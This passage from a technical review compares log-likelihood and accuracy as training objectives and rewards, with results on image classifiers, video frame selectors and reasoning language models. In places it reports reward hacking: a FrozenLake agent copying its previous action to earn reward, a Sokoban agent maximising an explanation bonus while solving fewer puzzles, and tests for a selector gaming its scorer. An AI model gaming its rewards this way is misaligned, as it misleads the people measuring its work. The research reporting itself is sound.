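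For every such loss, they prove that a classifier whose expected loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate. Their general formula, applied to log loss, implies

$$R - R^* \le \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

where $R$ is the classifier's error rate, $L$ is its expected log loss, and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier could reach. A log loss within 0.02 of the best possible therefore guarantees an error rate within 20 percentage points of the best. To tighten the guarantee to 2 points, the gap in log loss has to shrink a hundredfold, to 0.0002. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, prove that this square-root relationship holds for smooth losses in general, including cross-entropy over many labels.

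The theorem describes a model that has reached the best possible likelihood. Models A and B are both far from that point, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fall in accuracy on the way there. It also assumes that the model can represent any function and that there is enough data to measure the true expected loss.

### When the model cannot reach the optimum

*EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) uses a small example to show what happens when the model is too simple. The data are three points on a line, with the label −1 at −0.25 and 0, and the label +1 at 0.25. The model predicts the sign of $x - b$, so training can only move the threshold $b$. Any threshold above 0 and up to 0.25 classifies all three points correctly.

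Log loss is lowest at $b = 0.7$, where the model labels every point −1 and gets the third one wrong. With the slope fixed at 1, the predicted probability of +1 changes so slowly along the line that the three points must have similar probabilities. The loss is smallest when these probabilities average one third, the actual share of +1 labels, which leaves all of them below one half. If training started from $b = 0.125$, the mean log-likelihood would rise from −0.60 to −0.56 while accuracy fell from 3/3 to 2/3. A model that could also adjust its slope would avoid the conflict by making the probabilities change sharply between 0 and 0.25.

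The failure can be far worse. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) studies linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. It proves that for any convex loss of the usual kind, there are data for which a linear classifier is the best possible classifier of any kind, but minimising the loss selects weights that point in a direction almost unrelated to that classifier's. With three or more labels, logistic regression can choose the wrong direction even if its assumptions fail on only a tiny fraction of cases. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often real data behave this way.

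Cheng and Duchi also prove that a majority vote over the labels for each example removes the problem as the number of labels per example grows without limit, provided that the model class contains a classifier that always picks the most common label. The vote removes the noise, so the model no longer has to match in-between probabilities that it can't represent. The VQA dataset has ten answers per question, which would allow such a vote, but the proof doesn't cover a fixed number of labels.

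Mao and colleagues' bounds also apply to restricted models, with an added term called the minimisability gap. This gap is how much lower the loss would be if the model could choose its best setting separately for every input. In the three-point example, a separate threshold for each point could bring the loss to zero, so the gap is the whole remaining loss of 0.56 and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The gap should be smaller for large neural networks, which are far more flexible than a single threshold.

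Experiments that train directly on accuracy suggest that training on likelihood instead usually sacrifices little accuracy in practice. Karpukhin and colleagues replace a classifier's fixed scores with random ones, so that expected accuracy changes smoothly and training can follow its gradient. For linear models on ten small datasets, this method had the best or joint-best accuracy on the training data in nine cases, compared with three for their cross-entropy training. On held-out data it was best or joint-best in six, while a standard library's logistic regression, which also uses log loss, was best or joint-best in seven. İrsoy trained on sampled accuracy plus a small amount of log-likelihood, which cut the error on handwritten digits from 1.49% to 1.40% but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. İrsoy added the log-likelihood because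 sampled accuracy alone gave very small gradients early in training, as a plain probability reward does on hard questions.

### Classifiers that improve as their likelihood gets worse

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence that likelihood and accuracy diverge during training, but in the opposite direction from A and B. Likelihood on unseen images falls while accuracy holds or improves. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of photograph. Late in training, its test log loss rose, meaning likelihood fell, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was trading well-modelled probabilities for accuracy.

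*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports a longer run on CIFAR-10. The validation columns give results on images held out from training.

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The paper also explains the pattern, with a proof for linear classifiers. Once the model gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the training loss by making all its scores larger, which raises its confidence in every answer, including its mistakes on new examples. Suppose a two-label classifier gets nine of ten new examples right with a margin of 2 and the tenth wrong with a margin of −2. Its mean log loss is 0.33. If all the scores double, the loss on each correct example falls from 0.13 to 0.02, but the loss on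 the mistake rises from 2.13 to 4.02. The mean rises to 0.42, although no answer has changed. Meanwhile, the direction of the weights can still improve slowly, so the error can keep falling.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, split the test images into those a network classified correctly and those it got wrong. The rise in test loss late in training came entirely from the misclassified images, while the loss on the others kept falling. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem, because the checkpoint with the best calibration on validation data had a significantly higher test error.

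The pattern is still common. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) trained a BERT language model to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish text. The model's validation loss rose after the first few epochs, without a matching fall in its classification score.

In all these runs, likelihood on the training data kept rising and accuracy on new data mostly improved, so the runs don't show that pursuing likelihood lowers accuracy. However, choosing a model by its likelihood on held-out data can mean picking a less accurate one. In the CIFAR-10 run, a developer who did this would choose epoch 50 over epoch 4,000 and get 12.4% error instead of 8.9%.

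### The same separation in language models

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a conventional language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving after its loss on held-out text began to rise, meaning that the likelihood of that text was falling. Such tests usually count the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, so accuracy depends only on the differences in likelihood between options. The average difference between the correct option and the alternatives also kept widening during this period. If the correct option's log-likelihood falls from −2 to −3 while its best rival's falls from −2.1 to −4, the correct option becomes less likely, but its lead grows from 0.1 to 1.

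*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides a case in the other direction. It follows Pythia 160M, a small language model with publicly released training checkpoints. The model's mean loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. During that period, its accuracy on a task about pairs of names dropped below chance and then recovered. The task uses sentences such as "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben gave the keys to", where the model has to rate "Anna" as more likely than "Ben". Likelihood rose while accuracy fell, but it was the likelihood of general text. The result shows that an average over many kinds of prediction can hide a temporary reversal in one of them. It doesn't show that a rising likelihood for "Anna" would go with more wrong choices.

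Across separately trained models, better likelihood still tends to go with better accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model. Every method that altered the training text to get more from limited data beat the unaltered baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%. The model with the lowest validation loss wasn't the most accurate, but differences of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy, too little to rank models this small reliably.

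### Overconfidence and repeated attempts

Training can also make a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured this with pass@N, the chance that at least one of $N$ sampled answers is correct. They used cross-entropy to train Llama-3-8B, an open language model, to state the answers to 12,000 mathematics problems without any reasoning, then tested it on 500 others.

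| Epoch | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Likelihood can't rise while accuracy falls on a single question. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, its chance of at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$, which always rises with $p$. With several questions, the result also depends on how the probability is distributed among them. Chen and colleagues compare two models on two questions. The first gives a probability of 1 to the correct answer on one question and to a wrong answer on the other, while the second gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1. The first model succeeds on 50% of questions regardless of the number of attempts. The second succeeds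 on 10% at the first attempt, 81% within sixteen attempts, and nearly all of them eventually.

The trained model assigned a higher probability to its own greedy answer with each epoch, and by the end only a small share of its highly confident answers were correct. Easy training problems contributed most to this overconfidence. Late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems lowered the model's chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, while training on harder ones still raised it. The much larger Llama-3-70B showed the same decline.

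Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising success on one attempt, but this doesn't hold for averages over several questions, as we can see from models C and D. D has the better log-likelihood but the worse sampled accuracy. Within sixteen attempts, D solves practically every question, while C still solves only nine out of ten. Log-likelihood on a given set of questions is therefore higher for the model that does well over many attempts. The damage in the experiment is better understood as overfitting. Training raised likelihood on problems with known answers, which also made the model more confident in its wrong answers to new problems.

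Pass@N overstates the accuracy a user would see in visual question answering, because it assumes a perfect checker picks the correct answer, and a user asking about a photograph rarely has one. Pass@N matters more when fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning with accuracy rewards, because an overconfident model would fail every attempt on more questions.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train on the chance of success over $N$ attempts, with the loss $-\log(1 - (1-p)^N)$. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

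$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}$$

With $N$ at 256, this factor is 0.88 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, 0.21 at 0.01, and almost zero at 0.05. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once the model would probably find it within the allowed attempts. With $N$ at 1, the factor is always 1 and the method is ordinary cross-entropy. Models trained this way did best when the $N$ in training was close to the $N$ in testing, and models trained for many attempts did worse when given only one. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same kind of weight from a more general theory of how a model will be used after training.

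The problem was much milder when the model learned from worked solutions and reasoned before answering. Under cross-entropy, success on one attempt rose from 4.3% after the first epoch to 9.9% after the fifth. Success over 64 attempts rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by the third epoch, then fell to 60.9%. An approximate version of the new loss ended at 7.8% on one attempt and 64.3% over 64 attempts. The model's confidence in its most likely final answer also grew much less than when the model answered directly, which fits with overconfidence having caused the earlier decline.

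## Which reward works better in visual question answering?

Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two rewards in visual question answering by training the same frame selector with each. The likelihood reward led to more accurate answers on every benchmark they used. Part of the gap arose because training with the correctness reward made the selector worse, and the usual argument about sparse rewards doesn't explain that decline.

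### One selector, two rewards

A vision-language model can take in only a limited number of frames, and an evenly spaced sample from a long video often misses the moment the question is about. Chang and colleagues' frame selector takes 1.38 seconds per question on average on the Video-MME benchmark, compared with 214.6 seconds for a rival method that has a large model rate the frames.

The selector learns in two stages. The first uses labels that rate each frame's relevance. If the selector gives frames $i$ and $j$ the scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, its probability of ranking $i$ above $j$ is

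$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

and training raises this probability whenever $i$ has the higher label. A lead of 1 in score gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

The second stage trains the selector with reinforcement learning. The selector's sets of frames go to a frozen scorer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. In one version, the selector is rewarded when Qwen answers correctly, while in the other the reward is the log-likelihood that Qwen assigns to the reference answer. Training makes one pass through 150,000 video-question pairs.

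Chang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty, which keeps the selector close to its state at the end of the first stage, prevents reward hacking. They describe the relevance labels as human annotations, but state in the appendix that the dataset's creators used GPT-4o to construct the questions and rate the frames from 0 to 5. The penalty therefore keeps the selector close to what it learned from GPT-4o's ratings. Chang and colleagues report no run with a weaker penalty or no penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

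In the tests, Qwen used greedy decoding to choose a letter from a list of options. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Frames | Before reinforcement learning | Relevance-label reward | Correctness reward | Log-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| LongVideoBench | 8 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| MLVU | 8 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
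| Video-MME | 32 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 32 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| MLVU | 32 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 70.3 |

The likelihood reward beat the correctness reward by 0.8 to 4.2 points, with an average of 2.7. Compared with the selector before reinforcement learning, the likelihood reward raised scores by 1.6 points on average and the correctness reward lowered them by 1.1, so about 40% of the gap comes from the correctness reward making the selector worse.

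Chang and colleagues call the correctness reward too sparse. Sparsity can explain why a selector fails to improve, but it doesn't easily explain why it gets worse. When all eight attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, the reward has no effect, and the KL penalty alone pulls the selector back towards its starting point.

Lucky guesses may have caused the harm. On a question with four options, a model that hasn't seen the relevant frames will still pick the right letter about a quarter of the time. If one attempt in eight succeeds this way, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, the same as if its frames had shown the answer. Likelihood can distinguish a guess made with a probability of 0.30 from an answer given with 0.95. Alternatively, the settings may have suited one reward better than the other. The comparison is an ablation, a test of one component,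 in a paper that proposes the likelihood method, and Chang and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the learning rate or the penalty separately for correctness.

Training with the reward based on relevance labels left every score within 0.6 points of its starting value, so extra training alone didn't produce the likelihood reward's gains.

Chang and colleagues say they report results over multiple runs, but they give no measure of how much the runs varied. The one hint is that the likelihood-trained selector scores 58.7 on LongVideoBench with 8 frames in this comparison but 58.2 in the paper's main results. This unexplained half-point difference makes the 0.8-point lead on MLVU look fragile, though the leads of 2 to 4 points are harder to dismiss.

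Multiple-choice tests also suit likelihood well. When the answer is a single letter, the model doesn't split probability between different wordings of the correct answer, as it does between "8/5" and "1.6". The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about questions with open-ended answers.

### Does the gain carry over to another model?

A selector trained on Qwen's likelihoods could have learned to pick frames that make Qwen more confident in the right letter without containing any evidence for it. If so, the selector should help much less when another model answers the questions.

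Chang and colleagues tested this by training a second selector with InternVL-3-8B as the scorer. They then used InternVL-3-8B to answer questions with the frames each selector chose.

| Benchmark | Frames | Evenly spaced frames | Selector trained with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Selector trained with InternVL-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 8 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| LongVideoBench | 8 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
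| MLVU | 8 | 64.4 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Video-MME | 32 | 62.9 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| LongVideoBench | 32 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 61.9 |
| MLVU | 32 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 74.2 |

The two selectors never differ by more than 0.3 points. A selector trained on the model that answers the questions has no advantage, which is good evidence against this kind of reward hacking.

Results with two newer models show how much of the likelihood reward's own gain carries over to a different model. The improvement over evenly spaced frames can't show this because it combines both stages of training. Likelihood training raised all six scores with each model, by an average of 1.3 points with Qwen3-VL-8B and just over 1 point with InternVL-3.5-8B. The average gain with the scorer itself was 1.6 points, so roughly two-thirds or more of it carried over. These tests can't rule out that the gain depends on quirks all the models share,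 which is plausible if their makers trained them on similar data. Chang and colleagues also didn't run the transfer test on a selector trained for correctness.

### Rewarding the lead over the best wrong answer

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReFoCUS*, also trained a frame selector with a fixed model as judge, but they rewarded the correct option's lead over its strongest rival. If the model gives the correct option a probability $p^\star$ and the most likely wrong option $\tilde{p}$, the reward is

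$$r = \frac{p^\star - \tilde{p}}{p^\star + \tilde{p}}$$

This margin reward lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the correct option is more probable than every wrong one. Unlike likelihood, it therefore can't rise when the model's top answer changes from right to wrong. In the earlier example, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but a wrong answer overtakes it by rising from 0.35 to 0.55, so the margin falls from 0.07 to −0.10.

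Lee and colleagues compared the margin with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, under the same training conditions. They tested the selected frames on Video-MME with five answering models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each receiving 32 frames. The figures are average accuracies.

| Frames | Short videos | Medium videos | Long videos | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 73.8 | 61.0 | 51.9 | 62.2 |
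| Selected with the correctness reward | 75.3 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 64.6 |
| Selected with the margin reward | 75.3 | 64.1 | 56.8 | 65.4 |

The correctness reward accounted for three-quarters of the total improvement. The margin reward's additional benefit grew with video length, from nothing on short videos to 1.6 points on long ones. This fits the argument about sparse rewards, since a random set of frames is less likely to contain the evidence when the video is long.

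The correctness reward looks much better in Lee and colleagues' experiment than in Chang and colleagues', partly because the starting points differ. Lee and colleagues measure improvement over evenly spaced frames, and their selector had no earlier training on relevance labels. Against the same baseline, Chang and colleagues' correctness-trained selector also did well, scoring 57.3 on Video-MME with 8 frames, compared with 52.6 for even spacing. But its improvement came from the first stage of training, and training with the correctness reward then reduced it.

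Lee and colleagues' training procedure also made successes easier to find. They began with 256 attempts per question, each choosing 4 frames, and moved in stages to 32 attempts, each choosing 32 frames. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight fails entirely 66% of the time, a group of 32 fails 19% of the time, and a group of 256 almost never does. They also discarded questions on which the choice of frames made little difference to a fixed model's score for the right answer, which cut the training set from 962,000 questions to 393,000. This filter uses a graded score, so even the run with a correctness reward benefited from the kind of information that likelihood provides. The computing took about 1,000 hours on H200 graphics processors.

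Further tests suggest that the selector trained with the margin reward learned to choose frames relevant to the question. When Lee and colleagues gave it a different question about the same video, accuracy on the original question fell to 58.1%, below the 62.2% for evenly spaced frames. The selector also helped models not used in its training, including GPT-4o, whose Video-MME score rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the selector can inherit the scoring model's biases and blind spots.

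They didn't test plain log-likelihood, so we can't tell from their experiment whether likelihood would have beaten correctness, or whether the margin would have beaten likelihood. The experiment does show that a correctness reward's disadvantage can shrink to less than a point when the training procedure supplies enough successes.

Small differences in how a reward treats wrong answers can change whether it is positive or negative. *K-frames* (2025) subtracts the average log-probability of the wrong options from the log-probability of the correct one, then compresses the result into a limited range. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.40 and the three wrong ones have 0.55, 0.04 and 0.01. The correct option's log-probability is −0.92 and the average for the wrong ones is −2.81, so the reward is positive even though the model would answer wrongly. Lee and colleagues' formula gives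 −0.16 for the same probabilities. The *K-frames* selector trains only on multiple-choice questions, which makes the reward stable and reliable, according to the paper.

*MSJoE* (2026) also compares a richer reward with a bare right-or-wrong signal. Average accuracy on four video benchmarks fell by 3.9 points when its frame sampler trained on rewards of 1 and −1 instead of a reward that accounts for difficulty. This result supports using richer rewards in general, but it isn't specific evidence for likelihood.

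### Why some earlier systems avoided log-likelihood

Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, started with a log-likelihood reward and replaced it with a right-or-wrong one. Their system examines an image through a series of small patches, called glimpses, and learns where to look next. Under maximum likelihood, the reward for each choice of location was the log-probability of the correct label, which has no lower limit. When a glimpse misses the object, the correct label's probability can be tiny, and the penalty then causes a large, unhelpful update. Ba et al. therefore gave a reward of 1 if the correct label was the most probable and 0 otherwise, and subtracted a learned estimate of the expected reward.

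They changed only the reward for choosing locations, and the part of the network that names the object still learned from log-likelihood. The tasks were reading handwritten digits and house numbers. A classifier can soon get many of these right, so sparse rewards were probably less of a problem than in long videos. Their published results compare network designs rather than rewards, so they don't measure how much the change helped.

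Fisch, Lee and colleagues (2020) had the problem of sparse rewards in *CAPWAP*. Their system writes a caption for an image before anyone asks a question about it. A fixed question-answering model then uses the caption to answer a question, and the caption's reward is the word overlap between that answer and the reference answer. Early captions answered few questions, so almost all of them received no reward. Fisch and colleagues kept this reward but gave reinforcement learning a better starting point by first training the system on synthetic captions designed to contain the answers. The finished system's captions yielded up to 3.8 times as many exactly correct answers as captions from systems trained on generic descriptions. Chang and colleagues' first stage also improves the starting point, but they still found the correctness reward inadequate afterwards.

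### How large can a log reward become?

Ba and colleagues' concern reappears in Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, a study of vision-language models that play simple games and control simulated robots. After each move, the model compares its descriptions of the situation before and after, and scores each possible action as an explanation for the change. It earns an extra reward if it favours the action it actually took. One version of this reward is the action's log-probability minus the log-probability it would have under random guessing:

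$$r = \ln p(a) - \ln\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. With four actions, a probability of 0.999 gives a reward of 1.39, close to the maximum, while a probability of 0.001 gives a penalty of 5.52. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the model strongly favours "left" after moving right, so the correct action has a probability of about 0.000045 and the penalty is 8.62. (The paper prints 5.62 instead of 5.52 and 8.61 instead of 8.62.) The model's scores range from −5 to 5, which limits the penalty to 9.71, still seven times the largest possible reward.

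This imbalance makes the extra reward hard to combine with the reward for finishing the task. An occasional penalty can outweigh everything else if the extra reward's weight is high enough for the gains to matter, but the gains almost disappear if the weight is low enough to control the penalties. Liu and colleagues prefer a reward equal to the difference between the score of the action taken and that of its strongest rival, divided by the width of the scale, which reduces the penalty for the same mistake to 1.

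On FrozenLake, a game where the player must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the log-probability reward was unstable but led to a success rate of about 53%, and the margin reward did better. A right-or-wrong reward reached only about 30%. This may be partly because the model cheated, since it could earn that reward by copying its previous action from the game's history.

Chang and colleagues' method is less exposed to extreme values because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In a group of eight, every advantage lies between −2.65 and 2.65, however low a log-likelihood falls. But an outlier can still distort the comparison between the other attempts. Suppose three sets of frames have log-likelihoods of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. Their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training discourages the third set. Adding a fourth set with a log-likelihood of −10 changes the advantages to 0.70,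 0.57, 0.45 and −1.72. Training now encourages the third set nearly two-thirds as strongly as the first.

Limiting the reward itself, as the margin formulas do, prevents this but discards some information, since very poor attempts all receive nearly the same score. Chang and colleagues found that an unlimited log-likelihood reward can work with group rescaling, but none of these studies compares limited and unlimited versions on visual question answering.

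### A near tie in video generation

In one comparison in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, the choice of reward hardly mattered. The experiment trains a video generator rather than a visual question answering model, but a fixed vision-language model answers questions about the generated videos. One version of the reward used that model's written answers, and another used the log-probabilities of the reference answers. Training with either of these, or with a third version that gave more weight to the relevant parts of the video, produced scores between 54.28 and 54.54 on VBench-2.0, an automated test of video quality. The log-probability version scored highest.

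The model scored 54.09 before this training, so neither reward changed its score much. The log-probability result varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.38, almost as large as the improvement. Training lasted only 100 steps. A tie under these conditions could mean that the rewards are equally good, or that neither had enough time to make a difference.

The reward also averaged five yes-or-no checks for each video. A right-or-wrong reward averaged over five checks can take six values instead of two, so the attempts in a group are less likely to all score the same. Likelihood therefore has less of an advantage here than on tasks with one question per attempt.

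Likelihood was also useful in this study because it changes smoothly with the video's pixels, so the program can calculate which parts of the video affect each answer most. The final version of the method focused training on those parts, and its score rose to 57.69. A reward that records only whether an answer is right can't be used to identify those parts, since small changes to the pixels usually don't change it.

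### Has likelihood risen while accuracy fell?

No published experiment in visual question answering appears to show the likelihood of reference answers rising during training while accuracy falls. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few experiments could have detected it. Chang and colleagues, for example, report accuracy after a single pass through the data and don't report the answer likelihood their selectors reached, so their results can't show whether the two diverge later in training.

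The design of the frame-selection studies may also make a reversal less likely. The selector can change which frames the answering model receives, but not how that model turns frames into probabilities. The studies don't test a model that learns to answer questions itself, which has more ways to raise a likelihood score.

Lee and colleagues tracked both reward and accuracy during some runs. When they removed a bonus that encouraged the selector to keep trying different frames, it became overconfident, its choices narrowed quickly, and both measures levelled off at lower values. The reward didn't keep rising without accuracy. However, their reward was the margin, which is less apt than likelihood to rise as wrong answers increase.

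The closest cases come from other tasks. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, training on answer likelihood sometimes made the generated videos worse than those from the untrained model. With one check per video instead of five, the quality score fell from 54.09 to 51.34. With five checks but a much smaller scoring model (0.8 billion parameters), it fell to 51.85. Both runs rewarded higher likelihood of the reference answers, but the paper doesn't report how much that likelihood rose. With three checks and the larger scoring model, quality rose to 55.69, so rewarding likelihood doesn't always reduce quality.

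Liu and colleagues saw a clearer conflict when they gave their extra reward too much weight. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, raising the weight to 0.5 cut the success rate from 58% to 29%, while the extra reward quickly approached its maximum. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model became good at explaining its moves but solved fewer puzzles. Those runs used the margin version of the extra reward, so limiting the reward's size didn't prevent over-optimization.

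## What do controlled comparisons on text reasoning show?

The frame-selection studies trained a selector while a separate, fixed model answered the questions, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained language models that write their own reasoning and answers. They changed the reward, kept the rest of training nearly the same, and measured both accuracy and likelihood. The log-likelihood reward matched the accuracy reward when the models used greedy decoding, but fell well behind when they sampled their answers.

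### Five rewards on the same problems

The experiment used two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The training problems came from two mathematics datasets, MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), and had short answers that a program can check. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight problems, and RLOO converted the rewards into advantages. The accuracy reward was 100 for an exact match with the reference answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran each combination with two random seeds. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to state the reference answer without any reasoning.

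The table shows two of the four combinations of model and dataset. Accuracies are percentages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token of the reference answers, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means these tokens have a geometric mean probability of one half.

| Measure | Before training | Accuracy reward | Probability reward | Average-probability reward | Log-likelihood reward | Fine-tuning without reasoning |
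|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on MATH, greedy accuracy | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama on MATH, sampled accuracy | 10.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama on MATH, perplexity | 67.3 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR, greedy accuracy | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR, sampled accuracy | 11.0 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
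| Qwen on DeepScaleR, perplexity | 13.1 | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that all the likelihood-based rewards slightly beat the accuracy reward under greedy decoding, but the results are more safely read as a tie. With 32 attempts per problem, the log-likelihood reward led by 1 point for Qwen on MATH and nearly 4 for Llama on DeepScaleR, but it was slightly behind for Qwen on DeepScaleR, where the accuracy reward's result varied by 2.4 points either way. With four attempts per problem, log-likelihood trailed by about 1.5 points in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The fifth reward they tested divides the log-likelihood by the answer's length, which changed greedy accuracy by less than a point with 32 attempts.

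With sampling, training on the log-likelihood reward gave scores 7 to 13 points lower than training on the accuracy reward in all four combinations. Training on the probability reward gave scores within about 2 points of those from the accuracy reward, as we would expect, since the two rewards have the same expected value.

### Why the ranking depends on how answers are drawn

A model trained on log-likelihood somewhat resembles model A from the earlier table, which always ranked the correct answer first but gave it a probability of only 0.40. The reward does little to push that probability from 0.40 to 1 if doing so would leave almost no probability for the correct answer on similar problems.

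Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero, so a model trained on it keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This protects the model from being confidently wrong, but random sampling then often produces an answer other than the most likely one. The average-probability reward falls between the other two rewards on both sampled accuracy and perplexity.

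For a developer who will always use greedy decoding, the log-likelihood reward lowers accuracy on these problems little or not at all, and it makes the model's probabilities more informative. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens more strongly, should recover some of the lost accuracy, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues report results only for greedy decoding and for a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

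The choice of decoding also helps settle an earlier disagreement. Zhou and colleagues cited results from Tang and colleagues as evidence that log-likelihood methods do worse than accuracy rewards. Tang and colleagues sampled all their test answers at a temperature of 1 and found plain log-likelihood weaker than JEPO, which scores each group of attempts together. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the same order when they sampled. For Llama on MATH with four attempts per problem, sampled accuracy was 31.8% with log-likelihood, 35.9% with JEPO and 40.3% with the accuracy reward. Under greedy decoding, the corresponding accuracies were 40.6%, 43.2% and 42.1%, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-likelihood across the four combinations.

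Decoding can't fully explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues found that JEPO matched the accuracy reward on MATH even under sampling. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and fine-tuned it on the training problems first. They also gave the supervised term very little weight. They suspect that at higher weights the model memorises answers regardless of its reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' loss gives this term full weight, which may have contributed to the gap.

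### Accuracy and likelihood can move in opposite directions

Training Qwen on accuracy nearly tripled its greedy accuracy on DeepScaleR but raised its perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. One reason is that perplexity here is measured with a single line of reasoning per problem, and a model trained on accuracy tends to put most of its probability on whatever answer that reasoning reaches. Averaging the reference answer's probability over 32 lines of reasoning lowers perplexity to about 10.8, still far above the 1.8 of the model trained on log-likelihood.

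Tang and colleagues found a similar result on Numina, a harder set of mathematics problems, where training with an accuracy reward improved test accuracy but not the likelihood of the reference answers. Their checking program accepts any expression equivalent to the reference answer, so training can raise the combined probability of all acceptable answers without making the reference answer itself more likely.

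By contrast, fine-tuning without reasoning raised the likelihood of the reference answers but lowered both greedy and sampled accuracy in all four of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' combinations, although for Llama on DeepScaleR both drops were under 0.2 points. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, perplexity improved from 13.1 to 2.1, while greedy accuracy fell from 14.0% to 11.5% and sampled accuracy from 11.0% to 6.5%. No published visual question answering experiment appears to show this reversal. It arose here because the untrained models reasoned before answering and the fine-tuned ones didn't, so fine-tuning made the reference answers more likely while removing the step that helped the models answer correctly.

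Reinforcement learning with the log-likelihood reward improved both measures in every combination, and the models kept reasoning at length on these problems. Tang and colleagues noticed a much smaller reversal during reinforcement learning itself, when accuracy on the training problems fell slightly late in one run of a test on group size. They compare this to over-optimisation and attribute it to JEPO's objective, which favours one exact string, while their checker accepts equivalent answers.

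### When no program can check the answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets with long reference answers. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with written responses. Each supplied about 50,000 training examples. The table gives perplexity and, in brackets, the average number of reasoning tokens. This number includes formatting, which accounts for the five tokens listed after fine-tuning.

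| Model and dataset | Before training | Probability reward | Log-likelihood reward | JEPO | Fine-tuning without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
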